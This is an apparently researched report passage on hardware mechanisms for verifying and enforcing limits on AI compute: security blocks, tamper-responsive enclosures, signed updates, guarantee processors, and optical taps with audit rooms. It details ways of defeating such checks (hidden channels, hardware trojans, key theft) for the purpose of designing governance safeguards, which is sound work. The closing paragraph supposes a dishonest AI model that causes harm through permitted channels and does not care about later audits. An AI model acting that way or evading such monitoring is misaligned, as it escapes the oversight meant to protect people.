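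If the guarantee processor is on a separate chip, an attacker could detach it from the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues called this a major potential downside in their 2024 interim report. A designer can prevent separation by putting a physical barrier around both chips or by making the accelerator unable to work alone. The interim report mentions pairing the two cryptographically, so that an accelerator runs only with one particular guarantee processor. But if one circuit in the accelerator checks the pairing, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit.

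Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of checks instead. Small circuits called security blocks would sit throughout the accelerator, and each would do some essential piece of ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does no work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that approves use of the chip.
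3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops again.

An attacker, who usually needs only one flaw, would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the work those blocks do. The blocks contain no secret worth extracting, because checking a signature requires only a public key. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. A flaw in the shared design could still defeat every block at once, which is why Petrie suggests mixing several designs. An owner might also find a way to compute using only circuits that no block controls. Auditors would therefore have to check for complete mediation at the scale of single circuits, by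 examining the layout and confirming that several blocks control every path.

Security blocks control whether a chip runs but not what it computes, so they don't replace a guarantee processor. But they could make an accelerator depend on one. For licences checked by firmware, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authority issue a new licence only after auditors receive evidence that past use complied with the rules. If the authority applied the same rule to security blocks, an accelerator cut off from its guarantee processor would run only until its allowance ran out. With daily licences, the 13,000 GPUs in the earlier example could perform about 1.1×10^24 operations in that time, or about 1 per cent of a 10^26 limit. The blocks must be designed into the chip, so existing accelerators need an enclosure instead.

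### What an enclosure assures

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials, and estimate that doing so for accelerators would take two to ten person-years. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating them unnoticed on a large fraction of a data centre's chips would probably be difficult. The enclosure does not stop misuse before the next inspection.

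A tamper-responsive enclosure itself detects an intrusion and responds to it. Its walls contain a fine conductor in a dense pattern, and a circuit continually measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or moves the conductor. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one.

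What the enclosure assures then depends on the response. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, tampering wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs claims about the workload. Nobody can then produce false certificates in that device's name, but the accelerator might still compute. Permanently disabling it is optional. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this:

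- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the main die, so it suits existing accelerators.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that can close only once, could change the chip's circuits so that they no longer work. The maker would have to build them in.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn it out, though this is more experimental.

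For a rule about future use, the response has to finish before the intruder can disable the guarantee processor.

The enclosure can also generate a secret key from its own irregularities, as the structures around the fuses do in Davidad's concept. This kind of key source is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). It could measure the electrical properties of the mesh in the wall, so damage to the wall would destroy the key. This works without a battery, but generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the PUF with active sensors. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. A sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

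| Protection | What it assures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | An inspector can find out that someone opened it | Misuse before the inspection, or after inspectors lose access |
| Response that wipes keys | An opened device can no longer sign certificates | The accelerator may still compute |
| Response that disables the chip | An opened accelerator is useless | Attacks that avoid the sensors; false alarms |
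| Key derived from the enclosure | Damage destroys the key, even without power | Slow to respond; the accelerator may not need the key |

The strongest commercial enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The interim report said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably can, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Researchers with physical access have recently broken several commercial forms of protected computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the versions on AI accelerators need more research before governments can rely on them.

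The unknown cost per device matters because different violations require different numbers of devices. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it could spend up to $100,000 on each. An owner who needs 13,000 working GPUs to exceed a compute cap has to pay the cost for every one, and has to start with 26,000 if half the attempts destroy the chip. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one. An enclosure strong enough to protect a compute cap could therefore still be too weak to keep weights secret.

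### Heat and repairs

The top-rated enclosures were not built for anything that produces as much heat as an AI accelerator. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which has to pass through or around the protective wall. If the wall lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be thin and conduct heat well. The interim report calculates that a chip of 820 square millimetres producing 700 watts behind two centimetres of copper would be 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall. With 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be 73 °C, although newer packages spread the heat over a larger area. A wall two millimetres thick would reduce the difference to about 7 °C but leave less room for sensors.

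The enclosure could also surround the cooler, but then air or liquid would have to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. Heat also affects the sensors, so designers would have to calibrate them so that heat from a chip under heavy load doesn't register as an attack.

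The need for repairs also makes it difficult to keep an enclosure closed. Meta's largest Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems, which means at most about 360 hardware failures. At the same rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about one a month, or more than 50 over five years. Some of these would need only a restart, but a few spare accelerators might not cover the rest.

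If each enclosure held one accelerator, technicians could replace the whole unit, much as they replace faulty accelerators now. They would have to account for the old unit, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG report, suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

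### Owners who hide and owners who don't

An enclosure that a state can defeat may still deter a covert adversary, which fears being caught, even if it would not stop an overt one. Petrie and Aarne expect companies under domestic regulation to be covert adversaries. Such a company could tell only a few trusted employees about the tampering, since any of them might become a whistleblower. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, however, involved dozens of people. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the enclosure. If it abandoned the treaty openly, it could use thousands and apply any method they found to all its accelerators.

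When an owner is hiding violations, tamper evidence works best for those that require many chips. Suppose the owner of 13,000 GPUs opens 1,300 enclosures, and inspectors who can recognise an opened enclosure examine 30 at random. They have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that was opened. That chance falls to 3 per cent if the owner opens only 13, and to 0.2 per cent if the owner opens one.

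The owner might avoid inspection by claiming that the altered chips were lost, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". They suggest that each device record when it was switched off, so that the owner has to explain any gaps. They also suggest that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras. An authority that could refuse licences to missing chips would also help restore confidence after a genuine loss.

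None of this restrains a state that expels the inspectors. The protection that remains depends on the type of agreement. If the guarantee processors only verify compliance, the other parties will no longer accept that state's certificates and can respond at once, including by dropping the limits themselves. Aarne and Petrie think this would often make a verification agreement more stable than an enforced one, because the first state to leave gains only a small lead.

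A state can't simply abandon rules that its chips enforce, because the chips will still block forbidden work. But a state that had secretly learned to disable the mechanism could free its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. If it also had a veto over updates, it could stop the others from loosening the rules. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the possibility of this might make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. They see enforcement as more stable in one case, when breaking the rules at scale for even a short time could be decisive. With near-real-time verification, the violation might have to be decisive within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

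| Rule | Covert owner | Overt owner |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that past training stayed under a limit | Holds if inspectors check enough chips | Earlier certificates stay valid if the signing keys were safe; new ones stop |
| No future training above 10^26 FLOP | Holds well, since cheating takes thousands of altered chips | Holds only while disabling the mechanism on thousands of chips is too expensive or slow |
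| Send data only to approved chips | Weaker, since one altered chip can act as a bridge | Fails once the owner can alter a chip |
| Keep a model's weights inside the enclosures | Weak, since one opened device may be enough | Weak for the same reason |

### Updates as an authorised way in

An owner who can install new software on the guarantee processor can alter it without opening the enclosure. Since flexHEG's rules are meant to change, the design has to control who can approve updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. With seven parties and a threshold of five, a thief would need five private keys to approve an update, and any three parties could block one. The threshold could be higher for replacing the software than for adjusting a number within an agreed range.

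The signing keys and the people who guard them belong to the trusted computing base, by the panel's reasoning about exemptions. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys for operating licences, the chips that depended on them would also stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock all the chips.

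Signature checks don't stop an owner from reinstalling an older version that was also validly signed, as administrators can with some of the NVL72's firmware. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in secure memory and refusing anything older. The owner could also decline to install new versions, so Petrie and Aarne would require a licence that expires and specifies the oldest version allowed. The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock to enforce the expiry date. If it counted the chip's working cycles instead, an owner could leave chips idle and save the unused licence time for later.

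The licence period determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. With a period of three months, the 13,000 GPUs could finish an entire 10^26 run before a lower limit reached them. Davidad wants policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could be used in an emergency, and would send them over a link that physically carries data in only one direction. With ten-minute updates, the same GPUs would perform fewer than 10^22 operations before the new rule applied. But a chip that needs a new licence every ten minutes also stops ten minutes after its supply of licences fails.

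Frequent updates also conflict with the third 1972 requirement. Anderson's panel expected someone to certify a finished mechanism, while the access rights in its matrix could change every day. Changing a compute cap from 10^26 to 10^25 is like editing the matrix, since the software stays the same. A rule against a new training method may need new code, which somebody has to analyse before the old licence runs out. Putting more of the policy into parameters would keep one analysis valid for longer, but the designers would have to anticipate which rules the parties will want.

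In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, every approver has to sign a new rule set, which lasts for a limited time, such as three months. A smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current rules, so that a single approver cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. However, such a group could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder but would also let fewer approvers block one. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

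Owners may fear that later rules will be far stricter than the ones they accepted. Davidad would allow updates that permanently rule out certain future policies. Another proposal is a baseline rule set that nobody can revoke, under which a chip could always do small amounts of work. Any such promise has to be a fixed part of the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the baseline version had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

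### When the guarantee processor fails

Among thousands of guarantee processors, some will break. If their accelerators kept running, breaking the guarantee processor would be the easiest attack. Where the rules are enforced, the accelerator therefore has to stop when its guarantee processor stops. An in-line interlock does part of this automatically, because nothing can pass through one that has failed. But the accelerator could continue work that doesn't use that link, unless the failure also cuts off its power or licence.

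After a breakdown or an expired licence, the chip can halt until someone repairs the fault or supplies a new licence. But Davidad says that a device under physical attack "should fail bricked", or become permanently useless, and an accident can look like an attack. The sensors run on a battery when the main power is off. In the interim report's design, losing the battery as well triggers the tamper response, because otherwise an attacker could let the battery run down and then open the enclosure. A neglected battery could therefore destroy a working accelerator. Even if each device had a false alarm only once in 1,000 years, a cluster of 13,000 chips would lose 13 a year on average.

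Petrie's security blocks would also prevent an accelerator from running unmonitored after a restart, since without an allowance it can't start work before its monitor does. The guarantee processor has to keep its running totals in protected memory that survives a loss of power. Petrie and Aarne mention using three guarantee processors that vote, which would let the accelerator keep working if one disagreed with the other two.

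A verification agreement can let the accelerator finish its work if the guarantee processor breaks, and count those hours as unexplained. A hundred failures that each left one GPU unmonitored for a day would add 2,400 unexplained GPU hours. That amount is tolerable under a compute limit of 10^26 operations, but not under a ban on removing a model's safeguards.

Failures that affect every device at once are more dangerous. If the connection to the licensing authority goes down, licences that last several days leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a drive. A faulty update is harder to fix, because it may disable the software that would install the correction. The interim report left open how to recover from one without weakening security, since an attacker could also use an emergency route past the normal checks. A hostile state might try to trigger the tamper response across a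 rival's data centres. Owners therefore have good reason to prefer a response that only halts the chip, though parties worried about an overt adversary also have good reason to insist on one that destroys it.

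## Verifying the guarantee processor, and the proposal to do without a jointly trusted chip

Seals and signed updates keep a guarantee processor as its makers built it, so they also preserve any mistakes or hidden weaknesses. The third 1972 requirement, that the mechanism be small enough for people to check completely, addresses these flaws. Under a treaty, the checkers would come from rival states, and each state might suspect the other of planting a flaw.

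### What "small enough" asked for

Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small only so that people could verify it. To certify the system, they have to establish both that the mechanism works correctly in every case and that programs always invoke it, which is the second requirement.

Testing the system by attacking it is no substitute for verifying it. The results depend on the attackers' skill, and, as Anderson said of the tiger teams, neither a failed attack nor fixing known flaws shows that a system is secure. Petrie and Aarne plan similar exercises, now called red-team tests, for the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the rule checks. By Anderson's argument, these tests can reveal flaws in the design but cannot show that it is secure.

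The panel wanted a proof built in stages. Designers would first write a model, a formal description of an ideal system, and prove that nobody could circumvent the mechanism in that system. They would then turn the model into a detailed design, showing at each step that the design still matched the model. Finally, they would demonstrate that the finished system corresponded to the model and did nothing to circumvent it. Anderson argued that without a model, nobody can tell when a system is secure. Petrie and Aarne give 25 design goals for flexHEG, which are a useful start but not a model of this kind.

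### What each duty adds

A guarantee processor does much more than look up requests in a table. The next table covers the main duties that Petrie and Aarne give it, what each adds to the trusted computing base, and whether a separate, untrusted device could take over the work.

| Duty | What it adds | Could an untrusted helper do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the link, ideally at 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second | Fast encryption engines and a buffer | No, because the engines handle readable data |
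| Check the rules | A general-purpose processor and rule code that changes | In part, if a trusted core can check the helper's evidence |
| Accept updates | Signature checks, a list of approvers, a protected version number | No |
| Keep time and generate random numbers | A clock and a physical source of randomness | No |
| Store months of logs | A large memory | Yes, if the core keeps a fingerprint of the contents |
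| Recompute samples | About 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU | Yes, if the core compares the results |

Petrie and Aarne want protection against voltage glitches, and processor cores that run in lockstep so that a fault in one becomes visible, but even these defences add circuits. They estimate that the whole block would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, perhaps starting from an open design such as OpenTitan, a small security chip that checks a machine's firmware.

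Recomputation is probably the guarantee processor's largest duty. At the rate used for the NVL72, it would need 1/192 of a GPU's computing power, or about 1.3×10^13 operations a second. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and 1/192 of that is over 400 million, as many as 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks would contain. Many of these transistors would be in copies of one arithmetic unit, which an auditor could check once. The auditor would also need to check the circuits that feed the units and schedule their work. Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power might be workable.

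### A small core and an untrusted helper

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a division of labour that would shrink the trusted part. A small device, the instructor, sends the inputs of a sampled computation to a fast, untrusted machine, the executor. The instructor withholds the output that the owner claimed, so the executor cannot simply copy it. The executor returns its own answer, and the instructor compares that answer with the claimed output.

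TrustGuard, a research prototype, works on a related principle. As Cankaya describes it, a small device called a sentry sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The processor sends the sentry a record of the instructions it has executed. The sentry repeats the arithmetic, uses authentication codes to check data from memory, and holds back all output until the checks succeed. An FPGA version took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, because the untrusted processor still does the scheduling and memory management that account for most of a processor's complexity. A sentry for a GPU could not repeat every computation, so it would have to check a sample.

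In a guarantee processor divided this way, the core would hold the keys, check signatures, compare results and open or close the link. A faulty helper could raise false alarms but could not approve forbidden work on its own. It might do so in combination with the accelerator. For example, a company that built both chips could make the same hidden change to each, so that both produced the same wrong answer.

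For matrix products, the core could do without the helper by running Freivalds' test slowly. Twenty rounds on the 8,192 × 8,192 product discussed earlier take about 8×10^9 operations, or eight seconds for a core that performs a billion a second. The matrices could be stored in ordinary memory while the core kept their fingerprints. The core could check 3,000 products in under seven hours, enough to find a false one with 95 per cent probability if one in 1,000 is false. Breaking a compute cap takes weeks or months, so a core far smaller than 1/192 of a Blackwell could be fast enough if it receives the true matrices.

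The split helps least with encryption, because a flawed engine could send data out unencrypted or use a weak key, and the core might never detect it.

### Proving that no path avoids the processor

A proof that a guarantee processor never approves a message that breaks the rules would hold even if the processor were disconnected from the accelerator. For the accelerator to comply with the rules, every path between it and the outside must also run through the interlock. This depends on the accelerator's wiring, so work on the guarantee processor alone cannot establish it.

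Petrie and Aarne make this claim as part of their design but don't demonstrate it for any particular machine. The accelerator can remain an unverified black box, as they want, only if someone has shown by other means that data can't enter or leave it by another route.

How hard this is depends on where the interlock sits. A chip package has a fixed number of electrical contacts. If the interlock is just outside the package, inspectors could trace each contact on the circuit board and confirm that it leads to the interlock, a power supply or some other line they have accounted for. They would not need the chip's internal design, although power and timing channels would remain. An NVL72 with interlocks in its NICs would fail the same inspection, because its NVLink connections and the link to the host bypass the interlocks.

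If the interlock is on the die, the wires run inside the silicon, so inspectors need the maker's design files. They could delete the interlock from the circuit diagram and have software search for any remaining route between the outside contacts and the memory or arithmetic units, without having to show that the whole chip works correctly. But many routes depend on settings, and some control cores on an Nvidia GPU have access to the memory controllers, so the result must hold for every setting that firmware could choose. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the finished chip matches the files.

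Even a complete proof shows only that the design follows a written rule, and the rule may be wrong. Petrie and Aarne's list of likely attacks includes an owner finding a workload that should be forbidden but that the written definition permits.

### Davidad's case for verified software

Proof looks most promising for the guarantee processor's software. Davidad cites HACMS, a project of the US military research agency DARPA, which he dates to 2013–2017. He says it showed that engineers can create software completely free of exploitable bugs, so that the defender beats the attacker when both use the best possible methods. The technique is formal verification, in which a computer checks the proof that a program meets its specification.

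Davidad thinks no new research is needed to show that this is possible, but that a lot of work remains. His example is adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, and verifying the drivers too. He expects such proofs to take much less work with AI. "Small enough" to check would then include larger programs than it did in 1972, when GCOS III was far too big. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security code on its GPUs' control cores.

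Davidad limits his claim to software. He excludes supply-chain attacks and electromagnetic attacks by someone with physical access, and says it is less clear that anyone can secure hardware against physical attack. A proof about a program also assumes that the processor executes each instruction as its manual describes. Anderson made the same assumption about the Air Force's hardware, but a state that didn't make the chip has reason to doubt that assumption.

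### Trusting the silicon

One of the three ways Petrie and Aarne suggest to increase trust in the manufactured processor is to publish the design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1 per cent of the chips had been altered, 300 scans would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But scans do not help when the flaw is in the published design, since every chip will match it. They think it may be very difficult to rule out weaknesses planted by a state that took part in the design.

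The second is to run some or all of the logic on an FPGA. Anyone can audit the configuration that turns the blank chip into a guarantee processor, and the chip's regular structure might make physical irregularities easier to spot. The parties could also use different configurations with equivalent logic, so a manufacturer who wanted to hide a malicious circuit (a hardware trojan) would have trouble predicting which part of the chip to target.

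The third is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the outputs. Petrie and Aarne warn that one compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the accelerator. The problem is worst when the processors enforce rules. Suppose two rival states each supply one processor for an accelerator that one of them owns. If either processor can halt the accelerator, the rival can turn off the owner's chips. If both must agree to halt it, the owner can use its own processor to block the halt. A third processor could break the tie, but both states would have to trust its maker, and the flexHEG proposal exists because such a party may be impossible to find.

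### The case against a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya's 2026 draft recommends that researchers give much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that inspection can miss an attack. Researchers have built hardware trojans by changing only a chip's dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

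A reader of the draft replied that analysing the chip's random numbers would detect this attack, but that depends on how the attacker weakens the generator. Numbers made by encrypting a counter look random to anyone without the key, while an attacker who has the key can predict them all. An owner who could predict a guarantee processor's random numbers would know which computations it was going to check.

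*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, cites a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Besides tampering with dopants, such an adversary could corrupt a circuit design bought from another company or replace a die inside the package, and nobody could repair either flaw after deployment.

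According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". His last reason is that new accelerators take years to develop, while he wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

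### Taps, fingerprints and later audits

Cankaya's alternative is for each side to rely only on chips it made itself. The two sides would share only simple optical parts that both can inspect. The system would work as follows:

1. An optical splitter copies the traffic on the data centre's outside links. The simplest kind is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.
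2. A tap that the inspecting state trusts computes a short digital fingerprint of each group of packets. Its logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram it.
3. The tap sends only the fingerprints to the inspecting state. Another splitter gives the owner the same signal, and the owner recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the original data, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
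5. Later, the inspecting state chooses some fingerprints at random and sends its choices over a one-way link. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated audit room inside the data centre.
6. The owner, the inspecting state and a third party each supply a computer for the room. All three repeat the recorded computation and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

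Each side might still hide messages in the physical signal. A rigged tap, for example, could vary the exact timing or wavelength of its light. The owner therefore converts the signal to electricity and back before it leaves the building, and another splitter lets the inspecting state confirm that the fingerprints came through unchanged.

The owner could also hide data in the headers of outgoing packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* deals with this by placing an *active warden* in line with the traffic. The warden rewrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely and removes timing patterns. Some of these fields must be unpredictable for security, so the two sides generate them together with a coin-flip protocol whose result neither side can control. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months. The most advanced warden that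 Cankaya knows of ran on a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has built one in fixed FPGA logic.

This arrangement lets each state choose and clear the people who build its own tap, which restores an advantage the Air Force had with its mechanism in 1972. The tap is also much simpler than a guarantee processor, since it computes fingerprints without interpreting the data or applying any rules.

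Most of the complexity moves to the audit room. Its computers have to reassemble files from packets, rerun AI models and run whatever screening software the parties choose, perhaps including language models as inspectors. This is not small by 1972 standards. Cankaya accepts the greater risk because the room can be isolated, may need only three racks, and handles only a sample of the data. But the room contains the owner's secrets and computers built by the other side, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, which would block the result. The parties would therefore need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

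Other proposals still include a shared facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines simple verification hardware in data centres with one data centre that both sides have verified. It finds that this kind of verification could be possible within a few years of serious effort. Cankaya's audit room would serve a similar purpose without requiring both sides to trust the same computers.

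Storage would be a heavy burden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* notes that chatbots often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging. At that rate, a rack producing a million tokens a second would send at least 200 megabytes a second, and the owner would have to keep about 1.6 petabytes for every 90 days of traffic. Cankaya mentions that software able to regenerate the packets exactly would avoid much of this storage.

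### Repeating the work and judging the results

The audit works only if the computers can reproduce what the accelerator did. One commenter on the draft objected that exact repetition requires every library, kernel and data pipeline to behave predictably, and that a single software update could break it. The burden would also fall on honest users and might drive them to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, and pointed to DeepSeek V4, whose inference code is fully deterministic. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the previous ones. An auditor could still repeat one stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, but the owner would have to keep many such copies.

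Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room. They let an owner prove that a computation took place as described without revealing the data or the model. The proofs are slow to produce: an Nvidia A100 took about 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But Cankaya calculates that 100 A100s could prove about 11,000 of the 17 billion requests that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles each day. If none of those proofs failed, a verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules.

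That is a strong result against widespread cheating, but 0.028 per cent of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests. If an owner misused a permitted model only 1,000 times a day, a full year of such audits would have about a 21 per cent chance of sampling any of those requests. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect. Some forbidden uses, such as help with a weapon, might need far fewer requests.

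The auditors must also be able to recognise a violation. Several commenters doubted that language models would be reliable enough as inspectors. At 11,000 checks a day, an inspector that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000 would raise 11 false alarms daily. The threat of detection deters a covert adversary only if an alarm usually means cheating, and a patient cheat could wait until everyone had learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya's draft acknowledges this problem and calls for an agreed procedure for distinguishing faults from cheating, but doesn't supply one.

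### Guards, hidden channels and hidden data centres

Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring. Cameras, sensors or guards would record who enters the building and which devices they touch, and watch the perimeter and the taps' cables. Other sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts and seals. In return, neither side would have to inspect the inside of the other's chips, because neither would ever rely on a chip the other had made.

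The fingerprints account for the data centre's work only if all communication goes through the monitored links. Cankaya thinks jamming and power-line filters can realistically keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. One kilobit a second would carry about a gigabyte in 90 days. That is far too little for a leading model's weights, but enough for more than 150 million words of answers from a model run in secret.

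As a further check on undeclared work, Cankaya suggests timing how quickly a machine returns data from its memory. The inspecting state fills the memory with random data, then asks for unpredictable pieces of it. A machine can read its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. A late answer would suggest that the memory was in use for something else. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has distinguished machines in this way over a network.

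Training across several data centres is awkward to monitor because the links between them carry a huge amount of data. Cankaya proposes that inspectors tap random samples of that traffic, without the owner being able to predict which link they will choose. A commenter suggested also requiring the fingerprints of data leaving one monitored centre to match those of data arriving at another.

None of this covers a data centre that the inspecting state doesn't know about. A commenter argued that the scheme therefore needs chip tracking that both sides trust, and Cankaya agreed that the problem comes first but left it outside the proposal. Guarantee processors have an advantage here because they travel with the chips, so an accelerator that needs regular licences would stay restricted even in a hidden building, unless the owner had defeated its protection or obtained an accelerator without a guarantee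 processor.

### Recording a violation without blocking it

The taps record traffic, and the wardens clean it, but neither controls whether a computation may proceed. The system is therefore an audit trail rather than a reference monitor in the 1972 sense. If an owner sends a forbidden model out of the data centre, the fingerprints will later show that data left, but the recipient will already have the model.

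The delay matters less for slow violations, as with any monitor that only reads. A weekly audit could catch the 13,000 GPUs in the earlier example before they had done a tenth of a 10^26 run. Other states would still have to respond in time, and nothing in the system would stop the GPUs if the owner expelled the inspectors.

Giving the computers in the audit room the power to block an accelerator would bring back the problem of the two rival processors. When these computers disagree about a result, they can withhold it while people investigate. A device that controls an accelerator must either let it run or stop it during the investigation, and either choice favours one side. Separate chips, each trusted by one side, can therefore replace a jointly trusted chip much more easily for verification than for enforcement.

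One commenter raised the case of an honest owner with a dishonest AI model. A model with harmful goals could cause harm through permitted channels, and its traffic would still produce valid fingerprints. The prospect of a later audit deters states because they have to live with the consequences of getting caught, but it might not deter a model indifferent to what happened to it afterwards.
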